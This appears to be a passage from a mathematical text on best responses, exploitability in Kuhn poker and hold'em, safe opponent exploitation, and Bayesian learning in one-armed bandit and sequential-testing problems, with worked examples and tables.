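If q rises from just below 1/3 to just above it, her best action with the jack changes from always betting to never betting. Her payoff has a kink at 1/3 but does not jump because, like the value as a function of the belief, it is the largest of finitely many linear functions, in this case of q and r. Suppose she thinks q is 0.36 when it is really 0.3. She then checks the jack and gets −1, although a bluff would earn −0.95. She loses 0.05 by this mistake when she has the jack, or about 0.017 per hand.

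Kuhn found that the second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy, with q = r = 1/3. If he called less often, she would always bluff with the jack, and he would do better by calling more. If he called more often, she would never bluff, so she would bet only with the king, and he would do better by folding. A similar argument applies to r.

At q = r = 1/3 her two options with each card earn the same, so all eight combinations lose 1/18 per hand. Every combination and every mixture of them is therefore a best response, but most of the mixtures are not equilibrium strategies. In Kuhn's solution she may bet the king with any probability z, but she must then bet the jack with probability z/3 and call with the queen with probability (1 + z)/3. These proportions prevent her opponent from gaining by changing his strategy, though they don't improve her payoff while his strategy is fixed.

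With an ante of a and a bet of b, by the same calculation, she should bluff if q is below (2a − b)/(2a + b) and call with the queen if r is above b/(2a + b). When the bet is twice the ante, the first threshold falls to zero, so she cannot gain by bluffing. In Kuhn's equilibrium, too, the first player never bluffs when the bet is at least that large.

### The eight-card game

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2005), in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, applied the POMDP reduction to a version with eight cards, numbered 1 to 8, and the same betting rules. They call the first player the gambler and the second the dealer. Their hidden state is a position in the game tree, which specifies both cards and the betting so far. The gambler's belief starts with probability 1 on the position before the deal. Her first signal is her own card, and each later signal is the dealer's action,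 which she sees without error. They put the dealer's strategy in the transition probabilities instead of the observation model, which does not change the beliefs.

In this game, each *information set*, a set of positions that a player cannot tell apart, leads to exactly one belief. The gambler has eight possible cards and at most two decisions with each, so she needs an action at only 16 beliefs, although she has 3⁸ = 6,561 deterministic policies. Oliehoek and colleagues solved the finite belief MDP by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. In a game that ends, this gives the same answer as backward induction.

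The researchers first computed an equilibrium, which is worth 0.0625 coins per game to the dealer, and then computed each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy. The dealer's best response earned 0.0625 and the gambler's −0.0625, as the theory requires. The best responses agreed with the equilibrium strategies wherever those strategies bet with probability 0 or 1. At all other beliefs, both actions had the same value, and the researchers chose each with probability 1/2.

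The experiment is a good check on the reduction, but both opponents played equilibrium strategies, so there was nothing to exploit. It also shows that a best response can differ from an equilibrium strategy and still earn as much against these opponents, though it can earn less against others. In the three-card game, a first player who chose each action with probability 1/2 wherever she was indifferent would lose 1/18 per hand to the equilibrium opponent, but 1/6 to one who always called with the queen.

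### What a best response can win

The *exploitability* of a strategy is the difference between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against a best response. The second player who never bluffs and never calls with the queen loses 1/6 per hand on average to a best response, but could have guaranteed winning 1/18 on average, so his exploitability is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. If the players take turns going first, the value of a pair of hands is zero, so exploitability is what a best response wins per hand, averaged over the two positions.

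Matches against an equilibrium player do not measure exploitability. In Kuhn's game, each of the first player's equilibrium strategies loses 1/18 per hand whatever q and r are, so all five opponents in the table would look equally good. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake, such as calling with the jack, loses money even to an equilibrium player. A frequency mistake is a reasonable action taken too often or too rarely, and only an opponent who adjusts to it can profit.

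Their benchmark pits programs against a fixed approximation of an equilibrium in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and they note that it therefore detects only expected-value mistakes. The best language model they tested lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). They think such models are probably much more exploitable than this loss suggests, because the models randomise too little.

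The standard calculation of exploitability is backward induction on a larger scale. A program goes down the game tree and records, for each hand the opponent may hold, the probability that the deal and his strategy lead to this point. At the end of each line of play, it multiplies these weights by the payoffs. On the way back up, it takes the largest value at the player's own decisions and adds the values at the opponent's. The weights are her belief before division by the total probability. The program can skip that division because it would scale every option equally and leave the best one unchanged. With the queen in Kuhn's game, the weights are 1 for the king and r for the jack, so she compares −2 + 2r for calling with −(1 + r) for folding.

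The difficulty is the size of the tree. In two-player limit hold'em, where the bets have fixed sizes, one pass would take ten years at three billion positions per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to about a day on 72 processors. Their program goes through only the public events. At each one, it evaluates all of the player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together, which is possible because the opponent's actions cannot depend on which hand she holds. It also merges deals that differ only in the names of the suits.

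Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition were exploitable for between 135 and 422 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50. PULPO won the 2010 event that ranked programs by their total winnings against the field, despite an exploitability of 399, so the least exploitable program does not necessarily win the most.

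*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) used the same calculation to confirm that its strategy was close enough to an equilibrium to count as a solution. The threshold was an expected loss of one thousandth of a big blind per hand against a best response. Someone who played a best response to a strategy at that threshold for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and twelve hours a day, would still have about one chance in twenty of finishing behind.

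### Approximate best responses

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips and has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) proposed an approximation called *local best response*. It tracks the exact probability of each hand the opponent may hold, updating by Bayes' rule after each of the opponent's actions. It simplifies the planning by assuming that, unless the opponent folds immediately, both players will only check or call from then on, and it picks the action with the highest expected payoff under that assumption.

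Local best response is a legal way to play, so its expected winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response and are a lower bound on exploitability. Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 competition, had lost only about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the winner, but it lost about 4,000 on the same scale to local best response. All the competition programs Lisý and Bowling tested were exploitable for more than 3,180, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. They attribute most of this exploitability to *card abstraction*, in which a program treats groups of similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve.

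Local best response can win much less than a full best response because it ignores the value of waiting. Against an opponent who always calls, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and wins about 34. In another test, it lost 0.536 big blinds per hand to a program, while a full best response restricted to the same bets would have won 0.090. A poor result for local best response is therefore weak evidence that the opponent's strategy is sound.

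Another approach is to learn the best response with a single-agent learning algorithm, which can look for a policy that beats the fixed opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this in *Approximate Exploitability* by combining search with reinforcement learning. The result is again only a lower bound on exploitability. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) obtained some negative estimates this way in a game of dividing forces between battlefields, although true exploitability is never negative.

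Kubíček and colleagues also trained a no-limit hold'em program for four days without card abstraction. Over 900,000 hands it finished level with a recent version of Slumbot, at 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They report a local best response value of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 for the program. This is probably the program's own result in the same unit, since they plot it as head-to-head performance. If so, the program loses more than twice as much to local best response as it would by always folding, even though it matches Slumbot.

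### When the model of the opponent is wrong

A player rarely knows her opponent's strategy and usually has to estimate it from earlier hands. If she is unsure of q, only its mean matters for a single hand, because the payoff of any plan is linear in q. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the general point that a full best response to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse than a best response to the true strategy.

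Large errors in a player's model of her opponent can be costly, and the opponent may cause them on purpose by playing badly until she adjusts. Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game believes that her opponent never bluffs and never calls with the queen. Her best response is to bet every jack and fold the queen whenever he bets, which wins 1/6 per hand if she is right. If he knows she plays this way, he will call with the queen and bluff with the jack, and she will lose 1/2 per hand. An equilibrium strategy would lose 1/18 per hand in either case, so trying to exploit him gains her 2/9 if her model is right and loses her an extra 4/9 if he anticipates her strategy.

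One remedy is the *restricted Nash response*. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the player assumes that her opponent follows the modelled strategy with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to her, and she looks for an equilibrium of this modified game. In the example, exploiting him is worthwhile if p × 2/9 exceeds (1 − p) × 4/9, so she should play an equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3 and the full best response when it is above. Intermediate strategies do no better here, because for every unit she gains against the modelled opponent, she loses two in the worst case. The trade-off can be more favourable in larger games. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports that restricted responses significantly outperform simple mixtures of an equilibrium strategy and a best response.

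The player can also set a limit on her losses directly. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), a restricted Nash response is equivalent to a best response chosen from the strategies whose exploitability is at most some ε. If the player in the example accepts an exploitability of 1/9, she can improve her result against the modelled opponent from −1/18 to zero.

A similar problem arises for programs that recompute their strategy mid-hand, because their beliefs depend on how they think the opponent has played so far. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrate it with a coin game. The player earns 1 if she and her opponent both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. If she believes that her opponent has chosen heads with probability 2/3, her expected payoff is 2/3 whichever she chooses, so a program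 could settle on always choosing tails. An opponent who anticipated this would always choose heads and leave her with nothing. The usual safeguard is to recompute the strategy as if the opponent could first choose between playing on and taking a fixed payoff equal to the most he could get against the original strategy. An exact solution is then no more exploitable than the strategy it replaces.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the restricted Nash response to generate candidate strategies. Before the agent plays each candidate, the method computes a best response to it in the original game, which shows how much the agent could lose even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

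## Dealing with a partner of unknown trustworthiness: the effect of discounting

A hand of poker ends after a few moves, so a player has little time to use what she learns during it. Many interactions with the same partner continue indefinitely, and the only way to find out what he is like may be to risk a loss. Discounting then affects the best response, because it determines how much a player should risk now for information she can use later.

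Consider a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round the player either engages with her partner or stays out. Staying out gives her a payoff of 0 and no information. Engaging gives her +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 is 0.8 if the partner is trustworthy and 0.2 if he is untrustworthy. His type never changes, and he does not react to what she does. The game has finitely many states, actions and signals, so by the contraction argument an optimal stationary policy exists for any discount factor γ below 1, and in this game we can also write it down.

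### The belief as a random walk

Let b be the probability that the partner is trustworthy, so that the odds are b/(1 − b). A result of +1 is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely from a trustworthy partner as from an untrustworthy one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 4. A result of −1 divides them by 4. After s successes and f failures, the odds are the original odds times 4^(s−f), so the player only needs to remember s − f. Each time she engages, the logarithm of the odds moves up or down by log 4. It therefore follows a random walk that tends to rise with a trustworthy partner and fall with an untrustworthy one.

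Engaging once has an expected payoff of 0.6b − 0.6(1 − b) = 0.6(2b − 1), which is positive only if b exceeds 0.5. A *myopic* player, who cares only about the present round, would use 0.5 as her threshold.

Staying out leaves b unchanged, so if it is optimal now, it is optimal in every later round. The player therefore only has to decide when to quit. The value V(b) is convex, zero at b = 0, and never negative because she can always stay out. So it is zero up to some belief b* and increases from there. The optimal policy is to engage above b* and stay out below it.

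### Deriving the threshold

Suppose b is just above b*. A single failure would take the odds below the threshold, so the player's plan is to engage until failures first outnumber successes by one, and then quit for good. Let τ be the number of rounds this takes, which may be infinite, and let x be the expected value of γ^τ with a partner whose chance of +1 is p. If the first result is a failure, τ = 1. If it is a success, she has to fall back two steps, and each step contributes a factor of x. Hence

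x = γ(1 − p) + γp·x²,

and the relevant root is

x = (1 − √(1 − 4γ²·0.16)) / (2γp),

because p(1 − p) = 0.16 for both types. Write x_H for the value at p = 0.8 and x_L for the value at p = 0.2. The expected discounted number of rounds before she quits is (1 − x)/(1 − γ), and each pays 0.6 on average with a trustworthy partner and −0.6 with an untrustworthy one. The plan is therefore worth

0.6 [b(1 − x_H) − (1 − b)(1 − x_L)] / (1 − γ).

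V is continuous, so this must be zero at b*. The player should engage if

b/(1 − b) ≥ (1 − x_L)/(1 − x_H).

At γ = 0.9, x_H is 0.213 and x_L is 0.850, so the threshold odds are 0.150/0.787 = 0.190 and the threshold belief is 0.160. The last two columns of the table are for a player who starts at even odds and engages when she is indifferent.

| Discount factor γ | Threshold belief | Expected loss in the next round at the threshold | Quits when failures lead by | Chance of abandoning a trustworthy partner |
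|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 0.394 | 0.13 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.41 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.57 | 3 | 1/64 |

For γ close to 1, the threshold odds are about 2.2(1 − γ). The player loses about 1 in total to an untrustworthy partner, since she quits as soon as she is one behind. A trustworthy partner has a 3/4 chance of never putting her behind, and a lasting relationship with him is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as she becomes more patient.

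A player with a higher belief quits only when failures lead by some larger number k, the first at which the odds fall below the threshold. Falling k steps behind takes k successive falls of one step, so

V(b) = 0.6 [b(1 − x_Hᵏ) − (1 − b)(1 − x_Lᵏ)] / (1 − γ).

For each k, this is a straight line in b. As b approaches 1, k increases without limit, so V consists of infinitely many linear pieces.

### The value of information

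The gap between b* and 0.5 measures the value of information to the player. At γ = 0.9 and b = 0.16, engaging has an expected loss of 0.41 in the current round. It succeeds with probability 0.296, and a success would raise b to 0.43 and make the rest of the game worth 1.53. Discounted by one round, the expected value of continuing is 0.9 × 0.296 × 1.53 = 0.41, which offsets the loss. Because b is still below 0.5 after the success, she engages a second time at an expected loss. Only after a second success, which raises b to 0.75, does engaging have an expected gain in the current round.

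In the method that Zhu and Lin criticise, the player plans as if her present belief will never change. She uses the threshold 0.5 at every γ because she expects every later round to be like the current one. At γ = 0.99 and even odds, she earns 22.1 on average, compared with 28.1 under the optimal policy and 30 for a player who knows the partner's type. If her belief starts at 0.4, she never engages and earns nothing.

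The player needs no separate rule for when to experiment. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, point out that a plan that accounts for how each action will change the player's beliefs already includes the value of what the action may reveal. They add that explicit exploration may still be worthwhile if she can look only a few rounds ahead. In the present game with γ = 0.9, a player who looks only two rounds ahead uses a threshold of 0.407, much closer to the myopic threshold than to the correct one.

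### Results that are visible from outside

Now suppose the player sees how her partner would have performed even when she stays out, as an investor can follow a fund's published returns without investing. Only the observation model has changed. Her belief changes in the same way whatever she does, so the two actions have the same expected future value and differ only in immediate payoff. She should therefore engage when b is at least 0.5, for every γ.

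At even odds and γ = 0.9, the game is worth 2.33 to the player with visible results and 2.03 without them. If she knew her partner's type, she would expect 3. Visible results make the game worth more to her, but they also make her less willing to engage when she doubts her partner's trustworthiness, because she no longer has to engage to learn about him.

Staying out is also no longer permanent. If her partner is trustworthy, his successes eventually outnumber his failures for good, and by then she will be engaging in every round, however badly he started.

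### Abandoning a good partner for ever

If a player learns nothing about her partner while she stays out, she may play optimally and still quit a trustworthy partner without ever finding out. Let h be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes with a trustworthy partner. Either the first result is a failure, with probability 0.2, or it is a success, with probability 0.8, and failures must then gain two on successes, with probability h². Hence h = 0.2 + 0.8h², which has solutions 1/4 and 1. The relevant solution is 1/4 because successes are more likely than failures. The probability that failures ever lead by k is therefore (1/4)ᵏ. At γ = 0.9 and even prior odds, she quits when failures lead by two, so she abandons a trustworthy partner with probability 1/16.

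An untrustworthy partner is certain to lose her eventually. From even odds at γ = 0.9, this takes 3.3 rounds on average.

When she quits, she accurately believes that the partner has a 1/17 chance of being trustworthy. If she dealt with many partners, half of them trustworthy, one in seventeen of those she abandoned would be trustworthy. Another trial would help her find out which, but at γ = 0.9 the expected loss from it would exceed the value of what she would learn.

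The chance that she abandons a trustworthy partner also depends heavily on her initial belief. At γ = 0.9, the chance is 1/4 if her initial belief is exactly 0.160, and 1 if her belief is slightly lower than that, because then she never engages. Her expected payoff does not jump, because V is continuous and equals zero at the threshold.

### One-armed bandits and incomplete learning

Statisticians call this problem a *one-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. A gambler repeatedly chooses between a machine with unknown odds and a fixed payment, called the known arm, and she learns about the machine only by playing it. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) proves a general form of the stopping property. If discounting satisfies a certain condition, as it does when γ is constant, then once the known arm is optimal it remains optimal. *On the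 Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) analyses an arm that is either good or bad and has three possible rewards, which move the log-odds that it is good up one step, up two steps or down one. The optimal policy is again to quit once the log-odds have fallen to a fixed level.

Economists call it *incomplete learning* when a decision-maker who acts optimally may never discover the truth. An early example is *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which studies a seller who does not know the demand for her product and learns about it only from the prices she charges. Her optimal policy may lead her to settle permanently on the worse of two prices.

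*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) later showed that under general conditions the beliefs of a discounting decision-maker converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some problems. *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (Aghion, Bolton and colleagues, 1991) found that whether the decision-maker eventually earns the true maximum depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. In the engage-or-stay-out game, the choice is all or nothing, so the player cannot learn by making small adjustments that lose little payoff.

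Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, considered independent arms that each have finitely many possible types. They proved that the arm an optimal policy selects at any time has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice for ever. An arm of a better type is more likely to remain optimal if higher rewards are always stronger evidence for better types, as in the present game, but not necessarily otherwise.

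This kind of incomplete learning depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites Kelly's 1981 result that the corresponding policy without discounting leads to complete learning.

### More patience, smaller losses

At every γ below 1 the player may abandon a trustworthy partner, but her average loss per round from not knowing his type approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. This average is her total discounted loss multiplied by 1 − γ. If she starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, her average loss compared with a player who knows the type is 0.6x_Hᵏ with a trustworthy partner and 0.6(1 − x_Lᵏ) with an untrustworthy one. These losses fall from 0.063 and 0.350 at γ = 0.5 to 0.009 and 0.029 at γ = 0.99.

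Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove a much more general result. For a broad class of priors, the loss per round goes to zero at the same time for every possible truth, including the least favourable one. They assume a prior spread over all possible success rates, which excludes a prior on just two types, but the formulas above give the same conclusion for this game.

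The uniformity matters when someone chooses the type with the player's patience in mind. In one example, a seller secretly chooses the probability θ that her product works, at a cost of θ² per unit, and posts a price. The buyer initially thinks all values of θ are equally likely and can learn about θ only by buying. The joint gain is largest when θ is 1/2. When both are almost myopic, the seller does best with a product that almost never works, sold at a price of about 1/2 to a buyer who soon gives up. As both become patient, her best choice of θ approaches 1/2. But if the seller is much less patient than the buyer, she can profit from the buyer's persistence. A sufficiently patient buyer will keep buying through any given number of failures, so the seller can make most of the sales she cares about before the buyer gives up.

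In another of their examples, pessimistic commuters never try one of two roads. Road B always has a delay of 1/2, while road A has a delay of 1 with probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and otherwise no delay. New commuters expect a delay of 3/4 on A. If their discount factor is below 1/3, they all take B forever, although an empty road A would have no delay.

### Wrong priors

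A player with an incorrect prior may still do fairly well if she gives both types a positive probability. *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009) derives the payoff of such a player in a continuous-time version of the problem. In the present game, suppose that γ = 0.9 and half of all partners are trustworthy. A player with the correct prior then earns 2.03. A player who puts the proportion at 0.9 continues until failures outnumber successes by three, and earns 1.81. One who puts it at 0.2 quits once failures outnumber successes by one, and earns 1.91. But one who puts it at 0.1 never engages, so she earns nothing and never sees evidence that could correct her prior.

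A prior of exactly zero is worse, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds and zero odds remain zero. A player who gives her partner a 0.01 probability of being trustworthy will engage if γ is above about 0.9954, but with a probability of zero she will not engage at any γ. A player who is certain that her partner is trustworthy will never leave him, however often he fails. If he is untrustworthy, she loses 6 on average at γ = 0.9 and 60 at γ = 0.99.

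Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, give conditions under which beliefs about types lead to correct predictions. Suppose each opponent has one fixed type, the player's list of possible types includes it, and she gives every type on the list a positive probability. Then her predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate after enough rounds. The result extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer.

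A player can predict correctly without knowing her partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues describe an opponent who cooperates as long as she does, but after any defection has a fixed chance λ of defecting for ever. If λ may be 0.1 or 0.5, she can never be certain which it is, even after provoking him. Similarly, a player who has quit a trustworthy partner correctly predicts that she will see nothing more, but she would be equally correct with either type. Her mistake is about what would have happened if she had continued, which the theorem does not cover because it concerns only what will happen given how she actually plays.

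A bad prior may hurt even a player who quickly identifies her opponent's type, if the opponent reacts to her early moves. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of choosing a prior in 78 repeated games with two actions per player. The learning program always had the true type among its candidates and often identified it within three to five rounds. But the prior still had a significant effect on long-run payoffs, because different first moves led the opponent to adapt differently. The effect diminished if the program planned far enough ahead to steer play back to a better course.

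The theorem also requires the type to stay fixed. Suppose that one type always plays A, another always plays B, and chance draws the opponent's type anew each round. Once both actions have occurred, neither type could have produced the whole history, so Bayes' rule gives both probability zero. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy examine an alternative that adds each type's probabilities for the observed moves instead of multiplying them. This method learns the correct proportions if, in the long run, the types act predictably and differently. Otherwise it can fail even for a fixed type. In the engage-or-stay-out game, a player who started at even odds and always engaged with a trustworthy partner would reach a belief of only 0.68 that the partner was trustworthy, however many results she saw.

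### When the true type is not on the list

A list of possible types that omits the true one may be harmless. If the player considers only success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, her odds that the partner's rate is 0.8 will tend to rise when the true rate is above 0.5 and fall when it is below. Engaging also breaks even at 0.5, so her belief tends to move in the right direction.

When the partner's true rate is not on the list of rates she considers, whether she ends up choosing correctly depends on the symmetry of the list. Suppose she considers only 0.9 and 0.4, and the true rate is 0.65, so that engaging earns 0.3 per round. A success multiplies the odds of the better type by 2.25, but a failure divides them by 6. Twenty rounds with 13 successes and 7 failures therefore multiply the odds by about 0.14, and at any γ below 1 she is certain to abandon this profitable partner eventually. If the list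 is instead 0.6 and 0.1 and the true rate is 0.4, twenty rounds with 8 successes and 12 failures multiply the odds by about 100, and she may engage forever while losing 0.2 per round on average.

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) studies the long-run behaviour of a player whose prior is wrong in this way and whose data depend on her own actions. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, her action is optimal given the beliefs that best fit the data it generates. The paper shows that only a stronger, "uniform" version can be a long-run outcome. Engaging with the partner who succeeds 40 per cent of the time is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because 0.6 is the closer of the two listed rates to what she observes, and at 0.6 she should engage.

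Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a list of types *critical* if it can leave the player always believing she is acting correctly but never completing her task. In their example, the task is to choose the same action as an opponent who alternates between left and right, starting with left. If the only type on her list alternates starting with right, she chooses the wrong action every time. Another list contains a type that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each correctly predicts only about half of the opponent's moves, but both predict right on the second move, so she completes the task by then. A list can therefore be inaccurate without being critical. They recommend including a method that learns the opponent's behaviour from the data, which eventually makes the list uncritical if the method is guaranteed to find the right behaviour. In the engage-or-stay-out game,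 such a method would help only while the player continued to engage.

Spreading some probability over every possibility is not always enough either. Fudenberg and He give an example with two arms that can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The player gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all possible pairs of reward distributions. In fact, A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. Every optimal policy chooses A forever, at every discount factor. The player expects that if the pessimistic hypothesis is false, A will sooner or later pay something other than 1/2 and refute it without her having to try B. So she keeps choosing A, and each further payment of 1/2 makes her more certain that B is worthless.

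## Waiting for certainty when delay costs nothing: total and long-run average payoffs

In the engage-or-stay-out game, a player's loss per round from not knowing her partner's type approaches zero as γ approaches 1. A player who does not discount can avoid the loss entirely in this game, but only if she randomises or keeps track of the date. Against other opponents who are just as simple, she has no optimal policy, because she can always do better by waiting for a little more information before acting.

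### A finite problem without a best response

Suppose an opponent has chosen left or right, each with probability 1/2, and never changes his choice. The player may commit once, in any round, to either side. She then earns 1 in every round from then on if she picked his side, and 0 otherwise. She earns nothing while she waits, but in each round of waiting she receives a signal of his side that is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other signals. This is a POMDP with three actions and four hidden states: left and right before she commits, and success and failure afterwards.

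Each signal multiplies or divides the odds on a side by 4, as each result did with the partner of unknown trustworthiness. When the signals for one side outnumber those for the other by n, the odds on that side are 4ⁿ, so committing to it is a mistake with probability 1/(1 + 4ⁿ). Each signal is more likely to be right than wrong, so one side is certain to reach a lead of n eventually. The rounds spent waiting don't affect the long-run average, so a player who commits at a lead of n earns 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ) on average. This is 0.8 for n = 1, 0.941 for n = 2, 0.985 for n = 3 and 0.996 for n = 4, and the supremum is 1.

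No policy attains a long-run average payoff of 1. The player's payoff is the probability that she eventually commits and picks the right side. If she ever commits with positive probability, there is some round t in which she does so with positive probability. She has then seen t signals, so she is wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + 4ᵗ), and her payoff is below 1. If she commits with probability 0, she earns 0. The argument covers policies that randomise or use the whole history. It also applies to total payoffs if the prize is a single payment of 1.

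The direct existence proof for discounted payoffs built a new policy from the choices that a sequence of better and better policies agree on. Here, the policies that commit at a lead of n wait for more and more rounds as n grows, so the policy built from the choices they agree on waits forever and earns nothing.

The player cannot attain the supremum because the signals never remove all doubt. Suppose instead that each signal reveals the opponent's side with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. The player can then wait until a signal reveals the side, which takes ten rounds on average, commit to the correct side with certainty, and attain the supremum.

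### Discounting puts an end to the wait

With a discount factor γ below 1, committing correctly after T signals is worth γᵀ/(1 − γ), or γᵀ once all payoffs are multiplied by 1 − γ. The contraction argument guarantees a stationary optimal policy, and the policy's form follows from the convexity of the value function V. Let b be the probability of left. The value V(b) is at least b, because the player can commit to left at once, and V(1) = 1. The difference V(b) − b is convex, never negative and zero at b = 1, so if it is zero at some belief, it is zero at every higher one. Thus, if committing to left is optimal at some belief, it is optimal at every higher belief in left, and the same holds for right by symmetry. A player who starts from even odds therefore only has to choose the lead n at which to commit.

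To find the value of each n, let D be the number of correct signals so far minus the number of wrong ones, and choose x so that the expected value of γᵗxᴰ stays at 1 from round to round. This requires 1 = γ(0.8x + 0.2/x), or

0.8γx² − x + 0.2γ = 0.

The two roots satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1.25/γ and x₁x₂ = 1/4. When she commits, D is n with probability P = 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ), and otherwise −n. The delay T has the same distribution in both cases. Exchanging correct and wrong signals turns any sequence that ends at n into one that ends at −n, and divides its probability by 4ⁿ whatever its length. So if G is the expected value of γᵀ,

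1 = G[Pxⁿ + (1 − P)x⁻ⁿ].

Her expected payoff is GP. Solving for it, with 1/(4x₁) = x₂, gives

GP = 1/(x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ).

For n = 0 this is 1/2, the value of an immediate guess, and for n = 1 it is 0.8γ.

| Discount factor γ | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.720** | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.444 |
| 0.95 | 0.760 | **0.812** | 0.774 | 0.719 | 0.663 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.914 | **0.938** | 0.933 | 0.920 |
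| 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.990 | **0.991** |

As γ approaches 1, the value approaches 1, but the best lead grows without limit, so no single policy is optimal for all γ close to 1. By contrast, when the state is visible, an MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for every discount factor above some level, a result of David Blackwell's that Feinberg recounts. Such a policy, now called *Blackwell-optimal*, is also optimal for the long-run average.

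### A cost per signal, and Wald's test

An optimal policy also exists if the player doesn't discount but loses c for each signal and 1 for a wrong choice, and wants to minimise her expected total loss. By the same convexity argument, her best policy from even odds is again to commit at some lead n.

The difference D rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per signal on average, so its expected value when she commits is 0.6 times the expected number of signals. That value is also nP − n(1 − P). The expected number of signals is therefore

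n(4ⁿ − 1) / [0.6(4ⁿ + 1)].

| Lead n | Probability of error | Expected signals | Total cost at c = 0.05 | Total cost at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 2.94 | **0.206** | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 4.85 | 0.258 | **0.064** |
| 4 | 0.004 | 6.61 | 0.335 | 0.070 |

Raising the lead from n to n + 1 lowers the probability of error by about 0.75 × 4⁻ⁿ and takes about 1.67 more signals. The best lead therefore grows only logarithmically as the cost per signal, c, falls. At c = 0.001, the best lead is 5.

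This policy is an instance of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding between two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester works out how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio leaves a fixed interval. Here the ratio is 4 to the power of the lead, so the interval runs from 4⁻ⁿ to 4ⁿ. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that any test with error probabilities no higher than this one's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof uses a similar decision problem in which every observation has a cost.

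A sequential test can need far fewer signals on average than a fixed sample. Stopping at a lead of 3 gives an error probability of 1/65 and takes an average of 4.85 signals. Someone who fixed the number of signals in advance and then went with the majority would need 11 to do as well. The sequential test does occasionally take more than 11.

### Why nonnegative costs and nonnegative rewards behave differently

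If signals carry no penalty and only mistakes do, committing at a lead of n gives an expected penalty of 1/(1 + 4ⁿ). For a player who is sure to commit, minimising this penalty is the same as maximising her chance of being right, as in the original problem. But a player who never commits never makes a mistake, so waiting for ever is optimal when the aim is to minimise the total penalty, although it is the worst possible policy when there is a prize to win.

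The same asymmetry holds for total payoffs in general. Suppose that all costs are nonnegative, that there are finitely many actions and that the lowest achievable cost V(b) is finite. V satisfies the Bellman equation with γ = 1 and a minimum in place of the maximum. Let μ be the stationary policy that always takes a minimising action. Applying the equation n times gives

V(b) = (expected cost of μ over n rounds) + (expected value of V at the belief reached by then).

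The last term is nonnegative, so the expected cost of μ over n rounds is at most V(b) for every n. Its total cost is then at most V(b), so μ is optimal.

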